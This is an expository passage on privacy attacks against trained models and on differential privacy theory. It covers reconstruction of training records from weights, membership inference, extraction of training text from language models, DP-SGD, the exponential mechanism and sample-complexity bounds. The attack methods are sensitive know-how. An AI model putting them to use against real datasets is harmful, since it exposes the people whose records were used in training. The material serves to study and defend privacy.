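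These figures still come from a test that favours the attacker, who sets the threshold using the target's own training data. In a more realistic test, the attacker had to set a stricter threshold using the imitations, and only 1 percent of the candidate records were training examples. About 67 percent of the records that the attack flagged on the regularized CIFAR-10 network were then training examples, though this share varied widely between networks. Jebreel and colleagues conclude that such claims about individuals are less reliable than earlier work suggested. But an attacker still learns a great deal about a person when the probability that their record was used in training rises from 1 percent to about 67 percent. The rates are also averages over many records, whereas differential privacy has to protect each one.

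### Recovering the one missing record

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, studied the adversary who knows every training example except one. For logistic regression, they found a formula that recovers the missing example exactly. Logistic regression computes the probability q that the label is 1 from a weighted sum of the input's entries. Training minimizes a total loss, and at the minimum the gradients of the individual losses add up to zero. The adversary can compute all of them except the last, which follows by subtraction. For an example (x, y), the gradient is

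(q − y) · x,

where x includes a constant entry of 1. The corresponding entry of the gradient is therefore q − y, and dividing the whole gradient by it gives x. The adversary can then compute q from x, and so obtains y. A penalty on the weights only adds a known term. Whether the model overfits makes no difference.

No such formula exists for neural networks in general, so Balle and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the missing image from the weights of the first. Their adversary also knows the training procedure and the starting weights. They measured the mean squared pixel difference between each reconstruction and the true image, and did the same for the most similar image the adversary already had. Over 1,000 CIFAR-10 targets, the average difference was 0.0049 for the reconstructions and 0.0291 for the most similar known images. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten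 digits, the figures were 0.0089 and 0.0232. The MNIST networks were over 94 percent accurate and did almost as well on new digits as on training digits. The CIFAR-10 networks were only about 40 percent accurate.

Increasing the CIFAR-10 sample from 5,000 to 50,000 images did not weaken the attack. The attack also worked, though less precisely, when the adversary saw only the network's score for each class. It failed when the adversary did not know the random starting weights, but a developer who fine-tunes a public model starts from publicly known weights.

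Someone who sees two versions of a model needs much less knowledge. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, considered a person who asks a company to delete their data, after which the company retrains its model from scratch without them. The attacker has both models and a public sample from the same population, but no training data. For linear regression with coefficients w before the deletion and w′ after it,

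C(w − w′) = a · x,

where x is the deleted input, a is an unknown number, and C is a matrix that depends on how the entries of the training inputs vary together. The public sample provides an estimate of C, and the constant entry of x fixes a. On models that predict income from US census survey data, the attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly. It also rebuilt recognizable photographs from simple image classifiers.

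Bertran and colleagues also ran LiRA on linear models trained on the same income data, and the attack did little better than random guessing. A developer who relied on that test would have considered the models safe, but the deletion request still exposed the person who made it.

### Rebuilding a sample from the weights

In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022), Haim, Yehudai and colleagues attacked networks without knowing any of the training examples. Each network had learned from 500 images to separate either animals from vehicles or odd digits from even ones. The attacker had the weights and knew the range of possible pixel values. The attack recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but easy to recognize. The networks correctly labelled 77.6 percent of new photographs and 88.0 percent of new digits.

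The attack relies on a theorem about long training. Under certain conditions, the weights θ of a network that fits its sample approach, up to scale, a solution of

θ = λ₁y₁g(x₁) + … + λₙyₙg(xₙ),

with labels −1 and 1, where g(x) is the gradient of the network's output at x with respect to the weights. As in a support vector machine, the coefficient λ is zero for every example that does not lie on the margin, the set of examples closest to the decision boundary. The attack searches for images and coefficients that satisfy the equation, and it can find only examples on the margin. Haim and colleagues found that larger samples were harder to reconstruct.

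Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, extended the attack to several classes and reported preliminary success with 5,000 images. They also found that weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made reconstruction easier. Jebreel and colleagues included stronger weight decay among the measures that weakened membership inference, so a defence against one attack can make another attack easier.

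Each weight supplies one equation, and each unknown image adds as many unknowns as it has pixel values. This suggests that reconstruction becomes possible when the number of weights exceeds the number of examples times the number of values per example. *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)* (Iurada, Bombari and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks in which only the last layer learns. For 100 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 values each, the threshold is 307,200 weights. The reconstruction error dropped only around that size, and all 100 images were recovered at ten times that size. Fitting the labels required only about 100 weights. The paper's theorem assumes that the attacker knows the whole space spanned by the features of the training examples, as well as the weights. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (Tansley,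 Makhlouf and colleagues, 2026) proved that, for the same type of network, the weights before and after training are enough for reconstruction if the network is sufficiently wide. The required width is smaller when the data lie in a low-dimensional subspace.

*No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proved that infinitely many false training sets satisfy the equation used by Haim and colleagues, so having enough equations does not guarantee a unique solution. Many networks divide the input space into a large number of regions and are linear on each one. Within a region, two false examples on opposite sides of a true one can replace it without changing the sum in the equation. If the training examples do not span the whole input space, the false ones can lie arbitrarily far from them. In experiments, the attack became less accurate as the attacker knew less about the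 possible pixel values.

*Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that how much the equation determines about the examples depends on the function each neuron applies. In a two-layer network with linear neurons, the equation determines only a weighted sum of the examples. If the neurons square their input, it determines only a matrix of second moments. If they raise their input to the third power or higher, it almost always determines every example on the margin, provided there are enough neurons and the examples are linearly independent and of equal length.

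Haim and colleagues got better reconstructions from networks trained for longer, whereas Refael and colleagues argue that longer training makes the attack harder. Refael and colleagues deliberately leave out of their analysis what the attacker knows beforehand. A real attacker knows what photographs look like and may know most of the sample, so the existence of false solutions does not guarantee privacy.

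Language models can reproduce training text when prompted suitably. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) cites an estimate by Nasr and colleagues that an attacker could extract at least 0.852 percent of the training data of gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023. The extracted text included personal addresses.

### What private training prevents, and what it costs

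The usual way to train networks privately is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). At each step, it limits the size of each example's gradient, sums the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum. More noise gives a smaller ε.

Reconstruction is harder than membership inference, so preventing it takes less noise. Balle and colleagues proved that, under pure privacy, an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record is at most κe^ε, where κ is the best chance without the model. For a record of 100 random bits, κ is 2^(−100), and even at ε = 20 the bound is below 10^(−21). The same ε would not rule out an attacker who chooses correctly between two candidate records almost every time. In their experiments on MNIST, values of ε far too large to prevent membership inference stopped the reconstruction attack with little loss of accuracy.

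In *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2023) measured how much differentially private training reduces performance on three medical image collections. They scored the first two tasks with a correlation coefficient, which is 0 for random predictions and 100 for perfect ones, and the liver tasks by the overlap between predicted and true outlines. The last column of the table gives an upper bound on the share of images that an adversary with the strongest possible knowledge could reconstruct.

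| Task | Data | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 | Reconstruction bound at ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet, 165 classes of scan | 1.3 million images | 71.8 | 68.8 | 65.0 | 0.04% |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | 10,000 images | 51.7 | 37.5 | 15.6 | 1.22% |
| MSD Liver, outline of the liver | 131 scans | 91.6 | 74.7 | 42.8 | 17.96% |
| MSD Liver, outline of tumours | the same scans | 28.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 17.96% |

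Private training reduced performance only slightly on the large collection, but it made the tumour model useless. The guarantee for RadImageNet applies to single images rather than patients, and some patients contributed several images, so the protection per patient may be weaker.

Ziller and colleagues also tried a real attack, in which a malicious server coordinates training across hospitals and inspects their updates. The attack reconstructed nearly all images when training added no noise, and none when it did, even at ε = 10⁹. They conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential privacy is negligent. But an ε of 10⁹ guarantees nothing, and they warn that future attacks may come closer to the upper bounds. Someone with only the released classifier could not carry out this attack. *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*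 describes a similar test on chest X-rays. At ε = 10, a program that tried to predict patients' sex from the reconstructed images did no better than chance.

Private training also protects against membership inference. *DIME* (2026) reports five attacks on image generators trained on photographs of celebrities. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the attacks identified between 10.2 and 22.4 percent of the training images when the generators were trained without differential privacy, and at most 1.8 percent when they were trained with it at ε = 1, 4 or 10.

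Smaller amounts of noise also help in practice. In a CIFAR-10 experiment in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference* (2026), a little noise reduced the share of training examples identified from 15.6 to 4.9 percent, again at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. The noise lowered accuracy from 76 to 72 percent, and switching to a network design suitable for DP-SGD had already lowered it by 12.7 percentage points. The formal ε was above 10,000, so this protection holds only against the attacks tested. With stronger noise, a CIFAR-10 network in *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) leaked almost nothing to the attack, but its accuracy was only 37.55 percent.

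### Does accuracy require memorizing examples?

Better algorithms may reduce these losses, but some loss may be unavoidable. Vitaly Feldman gave a theoretical reason in 2020. Feldman considered populations made up of many groups, where members of a group resemble each other and usually share a label. The group sizes have a long tail, meaning that a large part of the population belongs to groups so rare that the sample contains at most two members of each. If a group has one member in the sample, that example may be the only evidence about the group's label. Feldman proved that, for such populations, a learner comes close to the lowest achievable error only if it fits the labels of these single examples. This is called memorizing a label, because the learner could not have predicted it from the other examples.

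Suppose 20 percent of the population belongs to groups that each make up 1/n of it. A sample of n examples contains exactly one member of a given group with probability about 1/e, or 37 percent, so about 7.4 percent of the population belongs to a group with a single example in the sample. If each group's label is random, like a coin toss, a learner that ignores these examples has an error rate about 3.7 percentage points higher than one that uses them.

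A private learner can make only partial use of these examples. Predicting a group's label here means guessing the label of its only example, so the bound on the informed adversary's guesses also applies to the learner. Under pure privacy with ε = 1, the learner must be wrong about at least 27 percent of these groups on average, which adds 2 percentage points of error. At ε = 0.1, the added error is 3.5 points, almost as much as from ignoring the examples.

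This conclusion does not hold if features shared with common groups predict the labels of rare ones, because the learner then does not need the single examples. Feldman's theorem also concerns the lowest error achievable with n examples, whereas a PAC learner only has to reach a given error α. In the calculation above, a learner that ignored all the single examples could still meet an error target of 10 percent.

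Gavin Brown and colleagues showed in 2021 that a learner may have to store inputs as well as labels. In their problem, each input is a string of m bits and belongs to a group. Members of a group share fixed values in about √m positions and have random bits everywhere else. A learner with one example of a group cannot tell which bits are fixed, so it has to keep information about a constant fraction of the example's bits, although most are irrelevant. They proved that for every accurate learner, the mutual information between a sample of n examples and the hypothesis is at least a constant times nm, a constant fraction of the whole sample. Pure privacy limits this information to about 1.44ε bits per example, so a purely private learner can be accurate on this problem only if ε grows at least in proportion to m.

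The proof applies to a specially constructed distribution and relies on groups with only one example. Feldman and colleagues studied learners that have k examples of a group and must distinguish its members from unrelated inputs. For the groups that Brown and colleagues used, the number of irrelevant bits a learner must store falls to about m/4^k, up to logarithmic factors and for k up to about log m. Going from one example to five reduces it by a factor of 256. For groups that form Gaussian clouds of points, a more natural model of real data, the number falls only in proportion to 1/k. Simple algorithms come close to both bounds, so collecting more examples of rare groups does reduce the need to memorize.

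Experiments support the connection between memorization and rare groups. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a training penalty stopped an image classifier from memorizing examples. The classifier then failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while larger classes improved only sometimes. But the penalty was very strong and may also have suppressed useful features. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) gives another reason to memorize. A linear model that fitted its sample almost perfectly learned features that occurred only once or a few times, and predicted well on inputs that combined them in new ways.

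A single example can also be rare within a common class. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) illustrates this with oddly written digits. A strange "3" shares few features with other 3s, so a network recognizes it mainly by memorizing its peculiarities, and DP-SGD limits such memorization.

More examples of a group also help a private learner directly. When the sample contains k examples of the group, group privacy replaces ε with kε in the guessing bound. At ε = 1, the lowest error the bound allows on the group falls from 27 percent with one example to 0.7 percent with five.

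## Pure privacy: choosing a hypothesis at random by its score

Adding noise to a cut-off protects the patients but ignores how badly the noisy cut-off classifies them. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues solved this problem for every finite class. Their learner satisfies pure privacy and picks one of the candidate hypotheses at random, with better candidates more likely. It uses the exponential mechanism, a selection rule that McSherry and Talwar introduced in 2007 for designing auctions.

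### The exponential mechanism

The learner needs a finite set H of hypotheses, which its designer fixes before seeing any data. For a proper learner, H is the concept class C itself. The score of a hypothesis is minus the number of examples it mislabels:

q(S, h) = −(number of examples (x, y) in S with h(x) ≠ y).

The learner then outputs h with probability

exp(ε·q(S, h)/2) / Σ exp(ε·q(S, g)/2),

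where the sum runs over all g in H. At ε = 1, each additional mistake multiplies a hypothesis's probability by 0.61. At ε = 0.1 the factor is 0.95, so the choice depends much less on the data.

To prove privacy, we replace one example in S and bound the change in the numerator and the normalising sum separately. The replacement changes the number of mistakes any hypothesis makes by at most 1, so the numerator changes by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Each term of the normalising sum also changes by at most this factor, so the whole sum does too. In the worst case the numerator rises while the sum falls, and the probability of h grows by a factor of e^(ε/2) · e^(ε/2) = e^ε. Since this bound holds for each hypothesis, it holds for every set of hypotheses, and δ = 0. The proof does not assume that any function fits the sample, so it still holds when examples contradict each other.

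### Ruth's record again

In the scurvy sample, the patients at levels 2, 24, 57 and 83 (Ruth) have the disease and those at 121, 153, 176 and 182 do not. Suppose the scale ends at 200 and we also allow the cut-off 0, which labels everyone healthy, so there are 201 candidates. At ε = 1 the exponential mechanism gives them these probabilities:

| Cut-offs | Mistakes | Number of cut-offs | Probability of each |
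|---|---|---|---|
| 83 to 120 | 0 | 38 | 0.97% |
| 57 to 82 and 121 to 152 | 1 | 58 | 0.59% |
| 24 to 56 and 153 to 175 | 2 | 56 | 0.36% |
| 2 to 23 and 176 to 181 | 3 | 28 | 0.22% |
| 0, 1 and 182 to 200 | 4 | 21 | 0.13% |

The cut-offs 83, 84 and 120 are now equally likely. If a patient with scurvy at level 60 replaces Ruth, the probability of publishing 83 falls from 0.97 to 0.89 percent, whereas under the largest-positive rule it fell from 100 percent to 0. The mechanism also works in the case where choosing at random among the cut-offs that fit failed. If a healthy patient at 84 replaces the one at 121, 83 is the only cut-off that still fits, but its probability rises to just 1.13 percent.

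With eight patients, the learner is not very accurate at this level of privacy, because the cut-off it publishes fits the whole sample only 37 percent of the time. It is much more accurate with ten patients at each of the eight levels. A cut-off outside the range from 83 to 120 then makes at least ten mistakes, and the learner publishes a cut-off inside that range 99 percent of the time.

The advantage over noise is clearest in the population where half the people have level 83 and scurvy, and the other half have level 84 and no scurvy. Laplace noise at ε = 1 almost never gave the right cut-off there. In a sample of 40 patients, 20 at each level, the exponential mechanism returns 83 with 99 percent probability. It rarely returns 82 or 84, even though they are close to 83, because each misclassifies 20 patients.

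### How many examples the mechanism needs

Let m* be the smallest number of mistakes that any hypothesis in H makes on the sample. The normalising sum is at least exp(−εm*/2), because it includes the term for the best hypothesis. The learner therefore picks any particular hypothesis with more than m* + m mistakes with a probability below exp(−εm/2). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability of picking one of them is at most |H|·exp(−εm/2). This is β when

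m = (2/ε) ln(|H|/β).

With probability at least 1 − β, the learner makes at most this many more training mistakes than the best hypothesis. A scale from 1 to 1,000 has 1,001 thresholds, including the cut-off 0. For ε = 1 and β = 0.05, the formula gives 2 ln(20,020), or about 20 extra mistakes. That is 2 percent of a sample of 1,000 patients and 0.2 percent of a sample of 10,000. A scale with a million levels raises the number only to 34, because the bound grows with the logarithm of the size of H.

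A PAC learner must also do well on new patients. In the agnostic setting, we divide the permitted error α into three equal parts. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of mistakes that one hypothesis makes on n random examples differs from its true error by more than α/3 with probability at most 2·exp(−2nα²/9). Adding this up over H shows that, with enough examples, the training error of every hypothesis is probably within α/3 of its true error. The best function in H then has a training error of at most OPT + α/3. The mechanism may add another α/3, and moving from training error back to true error adds the last α/3. Allowing each of the two random steps to fail with probability β/2, we find that

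n ≥ 6 ln(4|H|/β) · max{1/(εα), 1/α²}

examples are enough. This is the bound O((ln|H| + ln(1/β)) · max{1/(εα), 1/α²}) of Kasiviswanathan and colleagues. The term 1/α² is the usual cost of estimating error rates from a sample, so when ε is at least α, privacy adds nothing to the order of the bound.

The realizable case requires fewer examples. The true function belongs to H and makes no mistakes, so the normalising sum is at least 1, and the learner picks a hypothesis with M mistakes with probability at most e^(−εM/2). Consider a hypothesis with an error above α. Each random example has a chance of more than α of multiplying this bound by e^(−ε/2), so its average over all samples is at most (1 − α(1 − e^(−ε/2)))^n. Adding up over H, the learner fails with probability at most β if

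n ≥ ln(|H|/β) / (α(1 − e^(−ε/2))).

For the 1,001 thresholds, an error of 10 percent and β = 0.05, the formula gives 252 patients at ε = 1 and 2,031 at ε = 0.1. As ε grows without limit, the formula becomes ln(|H|/β)/α, which gives 100 patients. This is the classical bound, often called Occam's razor, for a learner that returns any hypothesis in H that fits its sample. For small ε, the private bound is about 2/ε times as large.

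Kasiviswanathan and colleagues conclude from their bound that if b bits are enough to write down any function in a class, a number of examples proportional to b is enough to learn the class privately, because it has at most 2^b functions. A neural network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has b = 32,000. At ε = 1, with the same α and β as before, about 560,000 examples would be enough. But the learner would have to score up to 2^32,000 networks, so the result shows only that this many examples would be enough, not that the computation is practical. The method also does not apply directly to infinite classes, such as thresholds whose cut-off can be any real number. The candidate functions must also be independent of the sample, although a recent version of the mechanism relaxes this requirement under approximate privacy.

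### Does the size of the class really matter?

The number of examples an ordinary learner needs depends on the VC dimension v, which can be much smaller than ln|H|. For inputs of k bits, Sauer's lemma bounds log|C| by a constant times v·k, so the mechanism may need about k times as many examples as an ordinary learner. Kasiviswanathan and colleagues left open whether a better private learner could avoid this factor.

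VC dimension alone does not bound the number of samples that a proper learner with pure privacy needs. Beimel, Kasiviswanathan and Nissim proved this in 2010 for point functions, whose VC dimension is 1, in *Bounds on the Sample Complexity for Private Learning and Private Data Release*. They used a packing argument, in which they found many samples that require different outputs and showed that a private learner cannot succeed on all of them unless the samples are large.

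Let the inputs be the 2^k strings of k bits. For each string j, imagine a population in which everyone has the input j and the label 1. A sample of size n from this population is always the list S_j of n copies of (j, 1). Only the point function at j, which we call c_j, labels j correctly, so every other point function has an error of 100 percent. A proper learner A must therefore return c_j on S_j with probability at least 1 − β.

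Now fix one string i and run the learner on S_i. This sample differs from S_j in all n examples, so by group privacy

Pr[A(S_i) = c_j] ≥ e^(−εn) · (1 − β).

This holds for each of the 2^k − 1 strings j other than i. The outputs c_j are all different, so we can add their probabilities, and since all of them are wrong for S_i, the total may not exceed β:

(2^k − 1) · e^(−εn) · (1 − β) ≤ β.

Solving for n gives

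n ≥ (1/ε) · ln((2^k − 1)(1 − β)/β).

If k = 40, there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. For a success probability of only 1/2, the bound is 27.7 at ε = 1, so the learner needs at least 28 examples. At ε = 0.1, it needs at least 278. Without privacy, one example is enough for these populations, and seven are enough for any population if an error of 10 percent is acceptable. Each additional bit of input adds 0.69/ε to the private bound, although the VC dimension stays at 1, so with infinitely many inputs no number of examples is enough for a private learner.

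These populations are so simple that the bound does not depend on α. Beimel, Brenner and colleagues (2013) obtained the missing factor of 1/α in *Bounds on the sample complexity for private learning and private data release* by giving most people the same fixed input and only a share α of them the input j. A learner still has to find j, but samples for two different values of j now differ in only about αn places, so privacy forces the learner's output distributions on them to be more similar. The lower bound becomes a constant times (k + log(1/β))/(εα), which matches the exponential mechanism up to a constant factor.

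The same argument applies to thresholds. Suppose half of a population has level t and scurvy, while the other half has level t + 1 and is healthy. Every cut-off except t mislabels half the population, so each t again requires its own output, and the number of examples needed for proper learning grows with log T.

### How improper learners escape

The packing argument works only because no output is right for two different samples. An improper learner can avoid the argument by publishing a function that labels many inputs 1, since such a function may be a good answer for many different populations.

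One way to do this is to run the exponential mechanism on a smaller set H that still contains a good approximation to every point function under every distribution. For k-bit inputs and a fixed α, Beimel, Brenner and colleagues describe such sets whose size is proportional to k. The mechanism then needs on the order of log k examples instead of k. But if α is below 1/2, any fixed set of this kind must have at least k functions. Fewer than k functions can produce fewer than 2^k different patterns of labels, so at least two of the 2^k inputs get the same label from every function in the set. If half the population has one of these inputs, half has the other, and only the first should have label 1, every function in the set is wrong about half the population.

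A random set does better. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (2019), in *Characterizing the Sample Complexity of Pure Private Learners*, use a list of (4/α)·ln(1/β) random functions, each of which gives every input the label 1 with probability α/2, independently of the other inputs. Let the true function be the point function at j. A function from the list labels j correctly with probability α/2. If it does, it can err only on inputs other than j that it labels 1, and these make up at most α/2 of the population on average. By Markov's inequality, its error is then at most α with probability at least 1/2. Each function in the list is therefore good with probability at least α/4, and the chance that none of them is good is at most

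(1 − α/4)^((4/α)·ln(1/β)) ≤ β.

For α = 0.1 and β = 0.05 the list has 120 functions, whether the inputs have 40 bits or 4,000. The learner draws the list without looking at the data, so this step reveals nothing about them, and then uses the exponential mechanism to choose a function from the list. The number of examples needed depends on α, β and ε but not on k. The fixed sets failed because each has a pair of inputs to which every function in the set gives the same label. A random list also has such pairs, but nobody can choose a population to exploit them before the list is drawn.

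With 40-bit inputs and α = 0.1, the published function gives label 1 to about 5 percent of all possible inputs, or 55 billion strings. If one of these strings came from a patient's record, a reader cannot tell which. The function can still be accurate because few people in the population have any of the other strings.

The original learner of Beimel, Kasiviswanathan and Nissim also needs only a constant number of examples, but uses a different method. It fits a point function to a random subset of the examples, then flips each of the function's 2^k labels with probability α/8. Including one more example changes the fitted function on at most one input, where the random flips could have produced either label. Like the learner for even and odd sums, it occasionally returns no answer, which hides examples that contradict the rest. Beimel, Brenner and colleagues prove that any purely private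 learner for points must output functions with many 1s if its number of examples grows more slowly than k.

Without privacy, the number of examples needed by proper and improper learners differs by at most a logarithmic factor in 1/α, so pure privacy causes the gap between a number proportional to k and a constant number.

### Representation dimension

Random lists also determine how many examples a purely private learner needs for any other class. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer define a probabilistic representation of a class C as a probability distribution over finite lists of hypotheses. For every function c in C and every distribution P of the inputs, a list drawn from the representation must contain, with probability at least 3/4, a hypothesis whose error is at most 1/4. The size of the representation is ln L, where L is the length of the longest list. The representation dimension of C,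 written r, is the smallest size of any such representation.

For point functions with α = β = 1/4, the construction above needs 23 random functions, so r is at most ln 23, or about 3.1, for inputs of any length. For any finite class, r is at most ln|C|, because a single list containing the whole class is a valid representation.

A small representation gives a private learner that needs few examples. The learner draws a list of hypotheses and applies the exponential mechanism to it, so the number of examples it needs depends on r instead of ln|C|. The definition requires only an error of 1/4 and a success probability of 3/4, but both can be improved. Joining ln(1/β) independent lists reduces the probability that none contains a suitable hypothesis to β or less, and adds only ln ln(1/β) to the representation's size.

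To reduce the error, the learner draws about 14 ln(2/α) such lists and forms every majority vote with one member from each. One of these votes is probably accurate. To prove this, we choose a hypothesis with error at most 1/4 from the first list and give more weight to the part of the population that it mislabels. The second list probably contains a hypothesis that does well on the reweighted population, so we choose that one, reweight again, and continue through the remaining lists. By the end, the inputs that at least half of the chosen hypotheses mislabel make up at most α of the original population. Boosting, a standard technique for combining weak classifiers, is based on the same idea. Here the idea is needed only to prove that a good vote exists, because the exponential mechanism selects the vote. The total number of examples is of order r/(εα), ignoring logarithmic factors in 1/α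 and terms that depend on β.

Conversely, every purely private learner gives a representation. Suppose such a learner A uses n examples and, with probability at least 1/2, returns a good hypothesis, meaning one with error at most 1/4. Let S₀ be any fixed sample of n examples, such as n copies of one example. For any c and P, A's probability of returning a good hypothesis, averaged over random samples, is at least 1/2, so it is at least 1/2 on some particular sample S. S and S₀ differ in at most n examples, so by group privacy A returns a good hypothesis on S₀ with probability at least e^(−εn)/2. The same S₀ works for every c and P.

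We can therefore build a list without any real data, by running A on S₀ about 2.8·e^(εn) times and collecting the outputs. The probability that none of them is good is at most 1/4, so these lists form a probabilistic representation of size εn + 1.02. Since r is the smallest possible size,

n ≥ (r − 1.02)/ε.

Concentrating most of the population on one input, as in the packing argument, adds a factor of 1/α to this bound as well. Pure privacy therefore requires r/(εα) examples, up to logarithmic factors, and the best method is always to draw a list and apply the exponential mechanism. According to Moran and Yan, these results answer the main questions about pure privacy, while the number of examples needed under approximate privacy and the best general method for it are still unknown.

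The proof also shows why pure privacy is so demanding. A learner that can find a function from the right sample must also have some chance of finding it from an unrelated one. The more functions the learner must find, the smaller each chance has to be, unless one hypothesis is accurate enough for many of them.

Alon, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Characterization of Private Learnability via Graph Theory*, describe the classes learnable with pure privacy using one distribution over hypotheses instead of a distribution over lists. They consider the probability that a random hypothesis fits a sample of n examples, in the worst case over all samples that some function in C fits. Labelling each input by a fair coin toss makes this probability at least 2^(−n). They prove that for every class, either no distribution does better than this for any n, or some distribution achieves at least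 1/p(n) for a fixed polynomial p. The class is learnable with pure privacy exactly in the second case. For point functions, independently giving each input the label 1 with probability 1/n achieves at least 1/(en), however many inputs there are. For thresholds on the whole real line, no distribution does better than coin tosses.

### A lower bound from the Littlestone dimension

The representation dimension is hard to calculate directly because it involves every distribution over lists. Feldman and Xiao (2014), in *Sample Complexity Bounds on Differentially Private Learning via Communication Complexity*, showed that it equals, up to a constant factor, the minimum number of bits Alice must send Bob in a communication problem. Alice knows a function c in C, Bob knows an input x, and they share a source of random coins. Alice sends Bob one message, from which he must work out c(x) with probability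 at least 2/3.

Given a representation, Alice and Bob use the shared coins to draw a list of hypotheses. Alice sends the position of a hypothesis close to c, and Bob applies that hypothesis to x. A protocol also gives a representation, because once the coins are fixed, each possible message defines a function that Bob would apply to his input. Messages of b bits therefore define a list of at most 2^b functions.

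This allowed Feldman and Xiao to prove that a purely private learner needs at least on the order of d examples, where d is the Littlestone dimension of the class. Take a complete tree of depth d that the class shatters, and give Alice d random bits. She follows the edges labelled with her bits down the tree and chooses a function c in the class that agrees with every label on her path. If Bob knows her first four bits, he can follow them to an input in the tree, and the label that c gives this input is her fifth bit. A message that lets Bob evaluate c therefore lets him guess each bit from the ones before it. If each guess is right with probability 3/4, the message must carry at least about 0.19 bits of information about each of Alice's bits, or about 0.19·d bits in total.

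For thresholds on T points, d is about log T, so the number of examples needed grows with log T even for improper learners. Unlike for point functions, improper learning reduces this number by at most a constant factor. Before this result, Beimel, Brenner and colleagues had shown only that a threshold learner needing fewer examples would have to publish functions that switch between 0 and 1 exponentially many times. Feldman and Xiao ruled out such a learner altogether. The exponential mechanism needs order log T examples, so it is optimal here up to constant factors. Thresholds on infinitely many points cannot be learned with pure privacy.

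The gap between the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension can be wider for classifiers with several inputs. A linear classifier compares a weighted sum of m measurements with a cut-off, and its VC dimension is m + 1. If each measurement has b bits, the Littlestone dimension is at least b·m(m − 1)/2. For ten measurements of 16 bits each, the VC dimension is 11 and the Littlestone dimension is at least 720. The number of training examples needed for pure privacy therefore grows with the square of the number of measurements, and with their precision.

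### Lines with a small Littlestone dimension and a large cost

A class with a small Littlestone dimension can still require many examples under pure privacy. Feldman and Xiao's counterexample uses a grid of p × p points, where p is a prime number and all arithmetic is modulo p. Each of the p² functions in the class corresponds to a line y = ax + b and labels the p points on it 1 and all others 0. A learner that predicts 0 until it has seen two different points with label 1 makes at most two mistakes, since two points determine the line, and so d = 2. Feldman and Xiao prove that Alice must send Bob at least log p − 7 bits if he may err with probability at most 1/5. The number of examples needed for pure privacy is therefore of order log p, which grows without limit as p increases.

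Random lists fail here because each hypothesis is good for only a small fraction of the lines. Suppose half the population is spread evenly over a line and the other half over the whole grid. A hypothesis with an error of at most 1/4 must give label 1 to a much larger share of the line than of the grid. But on a randomly chosen line, the share of points that a fixed hypothesis labels 1 is almost always close to its share on the whole grid. By Chebyshev's inequality, a hypothesis can be good for only about p of the p² lines. A list must therefore contain about 3p/4 hypotheses to include a good one for a typical line with probability 3/4, so r is at least about ln p. A random function has to be right about most of the p points on a line, whereas for point functions it had to be right about only one special input.

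With approximate privacy, the number of examples needed does not depend on p. Feldman and Xiao's learner divides the sample into blocks and runs a simple non-private rule on each. If a block contains two different points with label 1, the rule returns the line through them. If it contains only one such point, the rule returns the function that labels only that point 1, and if it contains none, the function that labels everything 0. The learner then finds the most frequent result and counts how many blocks would have to change to give a different winner. It adds Laplace noise to this count and publishes the winner only if the noisy count exceeds 1 + (1/ε)·ln(1/(2δ)). Otherwise it publishes the function that labels everything 0.

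Changing one example affects one block. If the winner stays the same, the noise hides the change in the count. If the winner changes, the count was 1 on both samples, and the learner publishes a winner only if the noise alone exceeds (1/ε)·ln(1/(2δ)), which happens with probability δ. Pure privacy would not allow even this small probability, because if the learner can publish a line on one sample, it must also be able to publish that line on the neighbouring sample.

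To be accurate, the learner needs most blocks to agree. They could fail to agree if about half of them contained two points with label 1 and the rest only one. The learner therefore chooses the block size at random from a range of powers of 2, few of which can lead to an even split. After a further step that improves the dependence on β, the learner needs on the order of log(1/δ)·log(1/β)/(εα) examples.

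A positive δ helps only if it is not too small. Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer show that the lower bound for pure privacy still holds, up to constants, when δ is below roughly e^(−8εαn). With 10,000 patients and ε = α = 0.1, this threshold is e^(−800), much smaller than any δ a clinic would have reason to choose. Their proof therefore does not apply even to a δ of one in a trillion, which in practice is hardly distinguishable from zero.

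## Learning thresholds under approximate privacy

Pure privacy requires more examples because an output that is likely on one sample must remain possible on every other sample of the same size. A positive δ removes this requirement. Outputs that would expose someone may now occur, provided that their total probability is at most δ. Each replaced record can reduce an output's probability by a factor of e^ε and a further δ, so the probability can reach zero. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^(−9), an output with probability 1/2 on one sample may be impossible on another that differs in 21 records. The packing argument therefore fails for larger samples.

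### Publishing a clear winner

Beimel, Nissim and Stemmer (*Private Learning and Sanitization*, 2016) used this freedom to learn point functions properly. For each level x, their learner counts the examples (x, 1). It then applies the same kind of test as Feldman and Xiao's learner for lines. It adds Laplace noise to the gap between the highest and second-highest counts, and publishes the point function at the level with the highest count only if the noisy gap exceeds a cut-off of order ln(1/δ)/ε. Otherwise it publishes a default, such as the function that labels everything 0. A proper learner can use a random point function as the default, because when there are many levels, a random one is almost certainly rare.

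Here replacing a record can take one example from the leader and give one to the runner-up, which changes the lead by 2, so the noise scale b must be 2/ε. With a cut-off of 2 + (2/ε)·ln(1/(2δ)), the test has probability at most δ of releasing a leader that one record could displace.

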